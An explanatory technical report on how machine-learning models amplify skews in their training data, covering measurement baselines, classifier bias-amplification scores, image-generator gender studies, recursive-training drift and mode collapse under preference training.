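# How deployed models amplify the distributions they were trained on

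## What counts as amplifying a distribution

In machine learning research, amplification means that a pattern is stronger in a model's output, or in the world after people start using the model, than in a stated baseline. Researchers use the word for image generators that draw hardly any female scientists, critics use it for software that directs police patrols, and legislators use it for social media feeds. These groups don't all mean the same thing, and much of the confusion comes from not stating the baseline. EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping algorithmic amplification* (2025) collected definitions from academics, campaign groups and platforms and found no standard one.

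### Shares, probabilities and answers

Here, a distribution is a list of shares that add up to 100%. For example, men might appear in 60% of the photographs in a collection and women in 40%. A model is a rule that a computer learns from examples (the training data) and uses to assign probabilities to possible answers. For a new photograph of someone in hospital scrubs, a model might assign "nurse" a probability of two thirds and "doctor" one third.

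There are two basic ways to turn those probabilities into an answer. Argmax prediction always gives the most probable answer, while sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the difference with the hospital case. Its imaginary collection contains pictures of female healthcare workers, with twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing in any picture to distinguish them. Argmax prediction labels every new picture "nurse", so the nurses' share rises from 67% to 100%. Sampling labels a random two thirds of them "nurse", so the share stays at 67%.

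In a collection with two nurses for every doctor, argmax prediction that always answers "nurse" is right two times in three. Sampling answers in the same 2:1 ratio is right only when the random answer matches the person in the picture, which has a probability of (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%. Argmax is therefore more accurate on individual pictures, but it never labels anyone a doctor.

Training data can misrepresent the world, so a model that copies them perfectly can still be wrong. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube and found women consistently shown as younger than men. The US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. In sales, women were the older group in every census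 year the researchers checked but the younger group in Google's images.

Deployment is putting a model to use, and retraining is fitting a new version of it to newer data. The two can form a loop. In Taori and Hashimoto's example, some users of a photo-tagging model accept its tags and post the pictures online. The developer later collects new training data from the web, which includes the model's tags, even those that mislabeled female doctors as nurses, along with tags people wrote by hand.

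### Three baselines

In a hypothetical example, category A is male doctors. Men are 50% of a country's doctors but appear in 60% of the pictures of doctors in an image generator's training data. Without the generator, magazines and websites would have kept choosing stock photographs by hand, and 55% of the doctors readers saw would have been men. The generator draws men in 75% of its pictures of doctors.

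| Baseline | Share of A in the baseline | Share of A in the output | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| True rates in the world | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| The world without the model | 55% | 75% | 20 points |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The model added 15 points to the share in its training examples, its pictures are 25 points away from the country's actual doctors, and releasing it changed what readers see by 20 points. The baseline can even determine whether the difference is positive or negative. A generator that drew men 52% of the time would be 8 points below its training data and 3 points below the world without it, but 2 points above the true rate. A regulator who wanted to cap amplification would therefore have to choose a baseline before setting the limit.

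Machine-learning researchers usually measure amplification against the training data, and they use "bias amplification" to mean that a model's predictions are more skewed between groups than those data are. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that a model scoring zero on such a measure is not necessarily unbiased, because its predictions are exactly as skewed as the labels in the dataset.

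How much a model appears to amplify a distribution depends on which training data its outputs are compared with, and the right choice is not obvious. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training images and captions are public. Women made up 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. The researchers' prompts never mentioned gender, and among training images of engineers whose captions did not mention it either, women also made up 10%. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. Across 62 occupations, the average amplification, measured as growth in the distance from an even split, was 12.57 points when the comparison included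 all captions that named the occupation. It fell to 8.66 points without the gendered captions, and to 4.35 when the researchers also kept only the captions worded most like their prompts.

The matched comparison is better for testing whether the model distorts what it learned about a given kind of text. The 25% figure still matters, because someone who types "engineer" gets 10% women from a model trained on data in which 25% of engineers were women, and the cause makes little difference to that person.

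Real-world rates seem to be a firmer baseline, though someone still has to choose which rate to use. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion and compared them with US labor statistics. Women are 48% of scientists in those statistics but were between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the images. The 48% covers fields as different as physics, which is about 20% female, and psychology, which is about 75%. If "a scientist" is taken to mean a physicist, the gap shrinks from 30–47 points to 2–19. The gap also depends on which region the labor data covers. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, found that in male-dominated professions the generators drew men 11.94 points more often than US labor data would suggest, and 8.48 points more often than global data would. Contreras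 works for the company whose testing tool the study used, and gathered the labor figures by querying four language models, so the decimals deserve little weight, but the same images still yield a different excess against each reference.

The baseline closest to what most people want to know about is the world without the model, but researchers usually can't observe it. Twitter came close to providing it in 2016, when it introduced a ranked timeline but left 1% of users on the old one, which listed posts newest first. Researchers could then divide a group of posts' reach among users with ranking by its reach among users without it. *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) accepts this as a reasonable measure for Twitter but denies that a newest-first list is neutral, since it rewards accounts that post a lot and has no defense against spam. *Making Amplification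 Measurable* (2023), by the same three writers, proposes measuring "relative algorithmic amplification", the change in what people are shown under one algorithm compared with another, with user behavior held constant. Researchers using this measure don't need a neutral baseline, but they do need to name the one they used.

A comparison can also miss past amplification that has already affected the baseline. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich showed this with a simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023). One hundred simulated accounts all had the same range of interests, but the ranking algorithm gave some of them an undeserved boost. Over 50 rounds, users followed some of the accounts they were shown. Lum and Lazovich then compared the ranked feed with a newest-first feed of followed accounts and measured no amplification, however large the boost.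 The favored accounts had already gained extra followers, so they appeared just as often in the newest-first feed. When the history was unbiased, a strongly boosted group got about four times its baseline exposure in the same comparison.

### Skewed data, errors and virality

A model can produce skewed output without adding to the skew in its training data. If the invented generator drew men 60% of the time, it would match its training data but still be 10 points above the true rate. Anyone who calls those 10 points amplification should add that they were already in the data, because they need a different remedy from skew the model adds. Switching from argmax prediction to sampling can at best bring the output back to 60%, and reaching 50% requires different data or a deliberate correction.

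Ordinary error is different from amplification. Suppose a classifier sorts 100 photographs, 60 of men and 40 of women, and mislabels six men as women and six women as men. It is wrong 12% of the time, but its output is still 60% men. For the output to reach 75% men, the classifier must mislabel 15 more women than men. Amplification therefore comes from lopsided errors, not from a high error rate alone. Errors at an equal rate in both groups move the shares toward 50%. If the classifier mislabeled 10% of each group, its output would be 54 + 4 = 58% men. The notion of error barely applies to an image generator, because no single picture of a male doctor is a mistake, and only the shares across many pictures can be off.

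Amplification can also make something rarer. Taori and Hashimoto trained a small language model to complete sentences from a dataset in which 23% of the text was toxic. Only 14.5% of the first model's completions were toxic. Many people would welcome that change, but it still counts as amplification because the share of non-toxic text, already the majority, grew.

In everyday speech, "amplified" often means that a post went viral. Stray and colleagues found definitions, some of them in draft laws, that count merely showing a post as amplifying it. In the comparative sense, a post with ten million views was amplified only if fewer people would have seen it otherwise, and many things spread quickly because people share them directly. In an interview with EU DisinfoLab, Oliver Marsch of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch similarly distinguishes content that gets high visibility through the system's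 own logic from content that gets disproportionately more than one would expect. His example of the system's own logic is a hiring program that favors men because it rewards resemblance to a mostly male workforce. Whether that program amplifies the workforce's skew depends on the numbers. If the workforce is 70% male, a program whose picks are also 70% male has reproduced the skew, while one whose picks are 85% male has amplified it by 15 percentage points.

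### Systematic amplification and random drift

Chance alone can also drive a share to an extreme. Suppose a bag holds six red and four blue marbles. You draw one, write down its color, put it back, and do this ten times. Then you fill a new bag with ten marbles matching the colors you wrote down, and repeat the process with that bag.

The procedure favors neither color. If the share of red is p, the expected number of reds in the next bag is 10p, so the expected share is still p. But once a bag comes out all one color, every later bag will be that color too, and every run eventually reaches this point. Because the average share of red across runs stays at 60%, 60% of runs finish all red and 40% finish all blue.

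*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies the same process using a coin. Each model estimates the chance of heads from n flips, then generates n flips for the next model to learn from, and the estimate always ends at 0 or 1. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) gives a more general proof. In it, each outcome's share is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value, and the process still ends with all the probability on a single outcome. Biologists call the equivalent process genetic drift.

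If we instead fill each new bag entirely with the majority color from the last one, every run ends all red, and the average jumps from 60% to 100%. This is systematic amplification, meaning that something pushes the share in one direction on average over many runs. A draw that favored red by only a point or two would also raise the average, but more slowly.

A single run that ends all red could result from random drift or from a biased rule. Telling them apart takes many runs or a close look at the rule. Taori and Hashimoto define amplification as an average over all the random draws of data and models, so pure drift scores zero even though each run loses a color. That is the right measure for detecting a systematic bias, but only one run happens in the world, and drift can remove a color from it as completely as a biased rule can. The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy, because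 larger samples greatly slow drift but do not correct a rule that always picks the majority.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares trained networks with pure drift and describes their behavior as drift plus a bias with a measurable direction and size. In its experiments, networks that generate sequences assigned some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than they would have under drift alone.

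### Where amplification can enter

Between the original data and the world after deployment, there are five places where a share can shift:

- the decision rule, if it gives the likeliest answer every time
- post-training, the later stage that makes a language model follow instructions and suit human preferences, which can end in mode collapse, with nearly all the probability on a few of the many acceptable outputs
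- people's response, when they act on a prediction and thereby change the outcome it was about
- the gathering of data, when new records come only from the places a model pointed to
- retraining, when one model's outputs become the next model's examples

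## How a classifier exaggerates the pattern it learned

A classifier is a model that picks one label from a fixed list. In Taori and Hashimoto's hospital example, the pictures contain no clues to the right label, so the most accurate classifier labels everyone a nurse because nurses are the majority. Even if only 51 of every 100 pictures showed nurses, the most accurate classifier would still label all 100 "nurse".

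### When the most accurate rule amplifies

Most photographs contain some clues. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how far the most accurate classifier then overshoots. In the simplest version of their setting, each picture comes down to a single number, such as a score for how much the clothing looks like a nurse's uniform. The scores of nurses and of doctors each follow a bell curve of the same width, and the averages of the two curves lie D standard deviations apart. If p is the true share of nurses, the best classifier labels this share of the pictures "nurse":

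1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The β term accounts for nurses being more common than doctors. The larger their share, the stronger the evidence a picture must contain before "doctor" becomes the more likely label. When there are equal numbers of nurses and doctors, β is zero and the classifier assigns each label half the time.

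The table below applies the formula to a 2:1 ratio. The last column gives the accuracy of a second classifier that uses the same clues but has its cutoff set so that it labels exactly two thirds of the pictures "nurse". With no clues, the second classifier has to label pictures at random, as sampling does.

| Distance between the averages (D) | Share labeled "nurse" by the most accurate rule | Accuracy of that rule | Accuracy with the share held at 66.7% |
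|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no clues) | 100% | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 0.5 | 92.3% | 67.5% | 63.8% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 71.9% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 85.5% | 85.3% |

Amplification shrinks quickly as the clues improve. Leino and colleagues also fitted a standard classifier to four public datasets that roughly meet the assumption of two bell curves. It overpredicted the larger class by 2 points in breast cancer data, where D was 1.81, and by 12 points in data on drug use, where D was 0.86 and the larger class had 78% of the cases.

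### Scoring the skew between groups

A hospital classifier that overuses "nurse" amplifies one label across all pictures. Bias amplification concerns the skew between groups of people instead, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the score that later work builds on. For an activity o and a gender g, they count the images c(o, g) in which both occur and compute a bias score:

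b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, woman) + c(o, man)]

If women are the cooks in 66 of 100 cooking pictures, the score for cooking and women is 0.66. The researchers compute it once from the training labels (b\*) and once from the labels that a trained model gives to new pictures (b̃). Mean amplification is the average change, counted toward whichever gender had the majority in training:

mean amplification = (1/|O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)], summed over all pairs with b\*(o, g) > 1/2

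Here |O| is the number of activities. The researchers tested models on two collections of web photographs. The first, imSitu, labels each picture with an activity and the people and things involved. They kept 212 activities and about 60,000 pictures. The second, COCO, labels the objects in everyday scenes. It has no gender labels, so they took gender from the captions and kept 66 objects that often appear with people. Their models scored whole combinations of labels (such as woman, cooking and spatula) and returned the highest-scoring one, which is argmax prediction applied to several labels at once.

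Men were 33% of the cooks in imSitu's training pictures but 16% in the model's labels. For "tuning", the share of men rose from 88% to 100%. Amplification averaged 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects, rising to 7.2 and 8.1 where one gender already made up more than 70% of the training examples. Only 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects showed any amplification.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that this score can have the wrong sign when one group is larger. In one of its examples, with the two groups here called men and women, 30 of 90 men are painting and so are 20 of 30 women. Women paint at twice the men's rate, but the score treats painting as a male activity because men, who outnumber women three to one, are 60% of the painters. Suppose a model identifies gender perfectly but labels every woman as painting and no man.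 It has exaggerated the association between women and painting as much as possible. Yet men's share of the painters falls from 60% in the data to 0% in the predictions, so the score is −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias.

Their replacement first checks whether a group and an activity occur together more often than expected by chance, given how common each is. It then measures how the activity's rate changes within each group. In the example, the men's painting rate fell from 1/3 to 0 and the women's rose from 2/3 to 1. Both changes go in the direction of the existing imbalance, so both count as positive, and the average is +0.33.

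That figure covers only one direction of influence, from a person's group to the predicted activity. A second figure covers the reverse, in which the activity sways the predicted gender. For a group a and an activity t, the two changes are:

- group to activity: P(model predicts t, given a person in a) − P(t, given a person in a)
- activity to group: P(model predicts a, given a picture of t) − P(a, given a picture of t)

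The measure flips the sign for pairs that don't occur together more often than chance, then averages over all pairs.

Separating the directions changed the interpretation of Zhao and colleagues' results. In pictures with keyboards, the men's share had risen from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky re-examined the released predictions and found that the model reported fewer keyboards in pictures of men than there were. But it labeled too many people as men, 78% of those pictured with keyboards when the true share was 70%, so a developer who retrained the object detector would have been fixing the wrong part.

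A simpler check cast more doubt on the reported amplification. The COCO model labeled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cutoff for answering "man" until the two shares matched, and average amplification on the older score fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Most of the average amplification on COCO therefore seems to have come from an overall tendency to answer "man" too often. That tendency would raise the men's share for nearly every object, and 87% of COCO's objects lean male by that score. The result doesn't prove that no stereotype grew, because an average near zero can hide pairs of objects and genders that moved in opposite directions.

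The directional measure can also miss bias when the dataset is balanced. Suppose half the men and half the women in a dataset are cooking, and a model labels 70% of the women and 30% of the men as cooking. Because the data favor neither group, the formula gives both groups the same sign, and the changes of +20 and −20 points cancel to zero. *DPA* (2024) proposes another score and argues that no earlier one could measure both positive and negative directional amplification in a balanced dataset. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) adds a score for test data that differ from the training data.

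Amplification scores also vary from one training run to the next. Wang and Russakovsky trained three network designs five times each to judge whether a face looked young or had a big nose. The designs ranked consistently by accuracy, but their amplification ranges overlapped too much to rank them. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported results without error bars.

The same researchers tested COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It showed almost no amplification, but among people who did not reoffend, the share it had rated high risk differed widely between the two racial groups they compared.

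### Why models overshoot

The bell-curve formula describes a classifier that has learned the data perfectly. Real training can add more skew, and Leino and colleagues traced some of it to weak features, which are clues that are only slightly informative. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to give weak clues too much weight when examples are scarce. If most of the weak clues point to the same label, these small errors add up. The researchers built an artificial dataset with two equally common classes, one strong clue for each class, and 1,000 weak clues that all pointed to the same class. The classifier overpredicted that class by 24.1 points, although the best possible classifier would have had no skew. In similar simulations, the excess fell as the training set grew.

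The researchers then removed weak features from trained models, choosing how many to keep to reduce the skew without lowering accuracy on the training data. In a network that judged whether celebrity photographs were "attractive", this cut the overprediction of one answer from 7.7 points to 0.2, and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. But on a dataset called "colon", the overprediction fell only from 23.1 to 22.6 points.

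Hall and colleagues tested other causes in controlled experiments where they created the groups themselves. They took standard collections of small images and randomly assigned each kind of object to a positive or negative class. They then inverted some of the images, as in a photographic negative, so that inverted images formed one group and normal images the other. In one setup they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. A model could then use the inversion to guess the class, much as it might use a person's gender to guess an activity. They measured the result with Wang and Russakovsky's group-to-activity score, averaged over at least 20 trained models.

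There was no amplification when the data had no skew, or when they were fully skewed and the model could not exaggerate the pattern further. In between, amplification generally grew with the skew until the data were close to fully skewed. Small and large networks both amplified more than medium ones. The researchers suspect that small networks rely on the easy signal, here the inversion, while large ones can learn both signals and use the group to make their predictions more confident. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, probably because the model had not learned the skew.

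Amplification was strongest early in training, fell as the network learned to recognize the objects, then rose slightly near the end. To test whether the early amplification occurred because inversion is so easy to spot, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect inversion and the object determined the group. The network now dampened the skew early in training. They also laid two pictures over each other, one showing the class and one the group, and varied which was more visible. Models dampened the skew when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture clearly dominated. Gender is often easier to recognize in a photograph than what the person is doing, so this may partly explain the imSitu result, although answering yes-or-no questions about tiny images is a very different task.

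*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derives some effects of this kind mathematically, but it compares errors rather than shares of labels. Suppose two models, each trained on one group, have average errors of 2 and 3, a gap of 1. A single model trained on both groups has errors of 2 and 4, a gap of 2. The ratio of the gaps is 2, and any ratio above 1 counts as amplification. The theory covers a version of ridge regression that imitates a very simple neural network. Ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs and penalizes large weights.

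Amplification starts because a shared model has a single set of weights for two groups whose true weights may differ. The same mistake in a weight also causes twice the squared error in a group whose inputs have twice the variance. Errors can grow sharply when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, because it can then only just fit every example, including the noise. The theory therefore predicts that amplification can occur even when the groups are the same size, and simulations matched this prediction. In the simulations that varied the penalty, models with more parameters than examples generally amplified the gap in error between the groups, and models with fewer generally narrowed it.

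A shared model can also help the weaker group. Subramonian and colleagues colored handwritten digits red or green at random and gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained on only red or only green digits had very different error rates. A network trained on both did about equally well on each color, because what it learned from the cleaner red examples also helped it read green digits. These results don't show whether a model exaggerates the share of each label, since it can do equally well on two groups and still predict "nurse" too often.

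### Image generators and the caption problem

Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It starts each picture from fresh random noise, so it resembles sampling more than argmax prediction and might have been expected to reproduce the shares in its training data. About two thirds of the amplification disappeared when they matched the training captions to their prompts. In their next experiment, they used the training captions as prompts and generated ten pictures for each, and the average amplification was only 0.68 points.

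That figure understates the model's amplification, because more than half of the captions state the person's gender and the generator matched the stated gender 98% of the time. Among captions that left gender out, amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures are small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

In training captions, "president" referred to the heads of Planned Parenthood, a local business association and a cricket board, among others. The prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produced national leaders. The two sets of pictures can differ in gender balance simply because the same word refers to different jobs.

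Some amplification remained after the matching, and its size depended on the prompt. It was 1.11 points for prompts asking for "a photo of the face of" someone in an occupation, too little to distinguish from zero, and 8.72 points for prompts asking for "a portrait photo". Seshadri and colleagues could not determine how much of this came from the component that reads the prompts, which another company had trained on unpublished data. The averages also exclude any occupations whose majority gender differed between the training images and the output.

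This problem affects some earlier claims more than others. A study that compared a generator's pictures with every training image whose caption mentioned an occupation probably overstated what the model added. Zhao and colleagues' results are not affected, because their models labeled new pictures from the same collections, annotated in the same way. The weak points in those results are the base rates and the cutoff. Comparisons with labor statistics are also unaffected, but they never isolated the model's contribution.

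Most of the newer tests make that last kind of comparison, and even those published in 2026 cover generators released between 2022 and 2025. Gupta and Brown tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, which drew men in 70% to 81% of pictures across 20 occupations. The share was lowest for the newest version and highest for the one before it. In a test of five occupations, they also made 100 pictures with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, and 68.5% showed men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. With only 20 pictures per occupation and one prompt wording, this is at best weak evidence of improvement.

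Their most extreme cases don't look like an exaggerated majority. Women are 82% of US social workers, but one version drew women in only 22% of its pictures of them. A model that exaggerated the workforce's pattern would have drawn almost only women. The gap looks more like a broad lean toward men in the training images, the model or both, similar to the surplus of "man" labels on COCO. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found the same overall lean in Stable Diffusion and in a newer family of generators called Flux. In Flux, however, occupations with a female majority became more female more often than they became less female. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found systematic biases in five generators, including Midjourney v6.1 and DALL-E 3, and reported that the established metrics agreed only partly with users' own ratings.

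Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, addressed more directly what the model adds. They used software to label the apparent gender of people in about 400 million web images. How often each gender appeared alongside a term in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This is good evidence that much of the bias comes from the data, but it doesn't rule out amplification. If every output were exactly twice as far from an even split as the training data, a straight line would fit the relationship perfectly even though the model had doubled the bias.

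### Is amplification the price of accuracy?

Skew improves a classifier's accuracy most when the model has the least information to go on. In the hospital example, holding the predicted share of nurses at two thirds lowers accuracy by 11 points when the pictures contain no clues. By the bell-curve formula, it lowers accuracy by only about 1 point when the averages lie one standard deviation apart, and by 0.2 points when they lie two apart. The common defense of skewed classifiers, that the skew makes them accurate, is therefore strongest when the accuracy comes from betting on the majority rather than from anything visible in the picture.

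Reducing amplification has often lowered performance only slightly. Zhao and colleagues tried to keep each activity's gender ratio within 5 points of the training data. Their procedure labels all the test pictures, lowers the scores of combinations that came up too often, and labels the pictures again, up to 100 times. Amplification on the test pictures fell by 40.5% for imSitu and 47.5% for COCO. Performance fell from 24.14 to 24.01 out of 100 for imSitu and from 45.40 to 45.38 for COCO. When Leino and colleagues removed weak features, accuracy usually went up.

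Wang and Russakovsky add that a classifier that is never wrong amplifies nothing. Perfect accuracy can still conflict with demographic parity, a fairness standard that requires every group to receive a label at the same rate. When the true rates differ between groups, a classifier can meet that standard only by making mistakes.

Argmax prediction doesn't always amplify, either. Taori and Hashimoto draw on earlier findings that networks trained until they reproduce every training label can behave like samplers when the right answer is uncertain. An extreme version would be a model that copies the label of the most similar training picture. Given hospital pictures that all look alike, it would keep the nurses' share steady and lose as much accuracy as sampling does.

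Tuning still involves a trade-off between accuracy and amplification. In Hall and colleagues' experiments, the penalty on large weights that gave the least amplification was almost three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy would miss it. Finding it requires knowing which group each person in the test data belongs to, and Dehdashtian, He and colleagues point out in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) that image datasets usually don't record this.

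## How post-training narrows what a language model says

A classifier that samples its answers keeps the shares it learned, but a language model may not, even though it also samples. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, when asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

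This concentration on a few answers is an example of mode collapse, a mode being a peak in a distribution. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*). In these image generators, one network makes pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. A generator trained on photographs of every breed of dog might fool the second network with convincing pictures of only three breeds. That was a failure of training, because a perfectly trained generator would have reproduced the whole range of training pictures. For language models, researchers usually compare a chatbot with its base model, which has been pretrained on huge amounts of text but not yet post-trained. Some of them argue that perfect training would make the collapse worse.

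### Preference training step by step

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on example conversations. Preference training often comes next. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what it does when raters disagree. The procedure has three steps:

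1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a reward model, which gives every answer y a score r(y). They fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).
3. Developers adjust the language model to raise the average score of its answers, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it was before this step.

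Step 3 maximizes this quantity:

average of r(y) − β × average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. Both averages are over the model's own answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model matches the reference model and grows as their probabilities diverge. The weight of the penalty is β. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut, targets the same optimum without a separate reward model.

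### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

If a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the scores that best fit their choices differ by r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is about 1.39 for an 80/20 split.

Now move a sliver of the model's probability from B to A. For each unit moved, the average score rises by r(A) − r(B). The penalty rises by β × [ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))]. As long as the gain is larger than the cost, more probability should move. At the optimum they are equal, and rearranging gives the odds of A against B:

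π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the first factor is 1. Slocum and colleagues say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. If 80% of raters prefer A (p = 0.8) and β = 0.1, the odds in favor of A are 4 to the 10th power, or 1,048,576 to one, so the model gives A 99.9999% of the time. Even if the reference model had given B four times as often as A, the odds would still be 4 to the 9th power, or about 262,000 to one.

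The formula gives these shares for A when the reference model has no preference:

| Raters preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.1% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Amplification here is measured against the split among raters, and it is systematic because it pushes toward the majority in every run. Only β = 1 reproduces the split. As β shrinks, sampling from the model increasingly picks the response with the highest reward score. Slocum and colleagues suggest that even when raters are nearly indifferent between two synonyms, the model would use one of them almost every time. In the table, this happens at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 a 51% preference grows only to about 60%.

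In practice, training may not reach this optimum. Developers stop after a limited number of steps. The same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so training can't set the odds for each pair of answers separately, and the reward model only estimates what raters would choose. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism against collectivism, and tested them at intervals. The favored side became more dominant with more training steps and with a weaker penalty. Stopping early is therefore a safeguard, though training may have to stop very early. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the favored side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. However, every example in that run favored the same side, which is a stronger signal than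 a split among raters.

### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the penalty meant to keep the model close to its reference does not guard against collapse. They count a model as varied only if it gives every high-scoring answer a high probability, and they show that the model that best meets the training objective often fails this test, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a penalty weight of 0.001 makes the higher-scoring one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

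They find a different problem when the rewards are equal. In mathematics training, developers usually give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For any two correct answers, the second factor in the formula is then 1, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference model. If one valid solution was 15 times as likely as another, it stays 15 times as likely, whatever the value of β. Training doesn't widen the gap in this case, but it never makes the rare solution more likely relative to the common one.

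Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) take the opposite view of the penalty in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, where one model learns to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another learns to catch them. They argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse because it leaves every possible output with some probability above zero. Under the formula, any answer the reference model can give does keep a nonzero probability, but that probability can be as small as one in 10^43, which is also consistent with the view of GX-Chen and colleagues. In the 80/20 example, the minority answer has a probability of about one in a million, so someone who asked a thousand times would have roughly a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which would remove it altogether. The definition of mode collapse used by GX-Chen and colleagues is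 therefore the relevant one for users.

A strong enough penalty preserves variety. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer scores 0.75 and a rarer one scores 1.0, and the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The two become equally likely when the penalty weight β is 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.132. The higher-scoring answer dominates at lower weights, and the more familiar one at higher weights. The balancing weight depends on the pair, so no single setting can balance every pair of good answers.

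Sinha and colleagues analyze how answer probabilities change during training without a penalty. In their analysis, each answer gets a push equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and the rest of the model's output is wrong, the average reward is 0.5. Both correct answers then have an advantage of 0.5, but their pushes are 0.15 and 0.10, so the gap between their probabilities widens even though neither answer is better. As wrong answers become rarer, the advantage of correct answers shrinks and the gap grows more slowly.

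### A liking for familiar text

Raters can cause narrowing even when they have no disagreement about quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people like text that is familiar and easy to read, a tendency they call typicality bias, and that the reward model learns this liking along with everything else. They write the reward as real usefulness plus a bonus for typical text, with some noise:

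r(y) = r_true(y) + α × ln π_ref(y)

The bonus uses the base model's own probabilities as a stand-in for typicality, and α is its strength. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

For two equally good jokes, the last factor is the same, so only the exponent γ matters. Suppose the base model tells one joke twice as often as the other. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and that joke becomes four times as likely as the other. If α is four times β, it becomes 32 times as likely. With no typicality bias, the ratio would stay at two to one.

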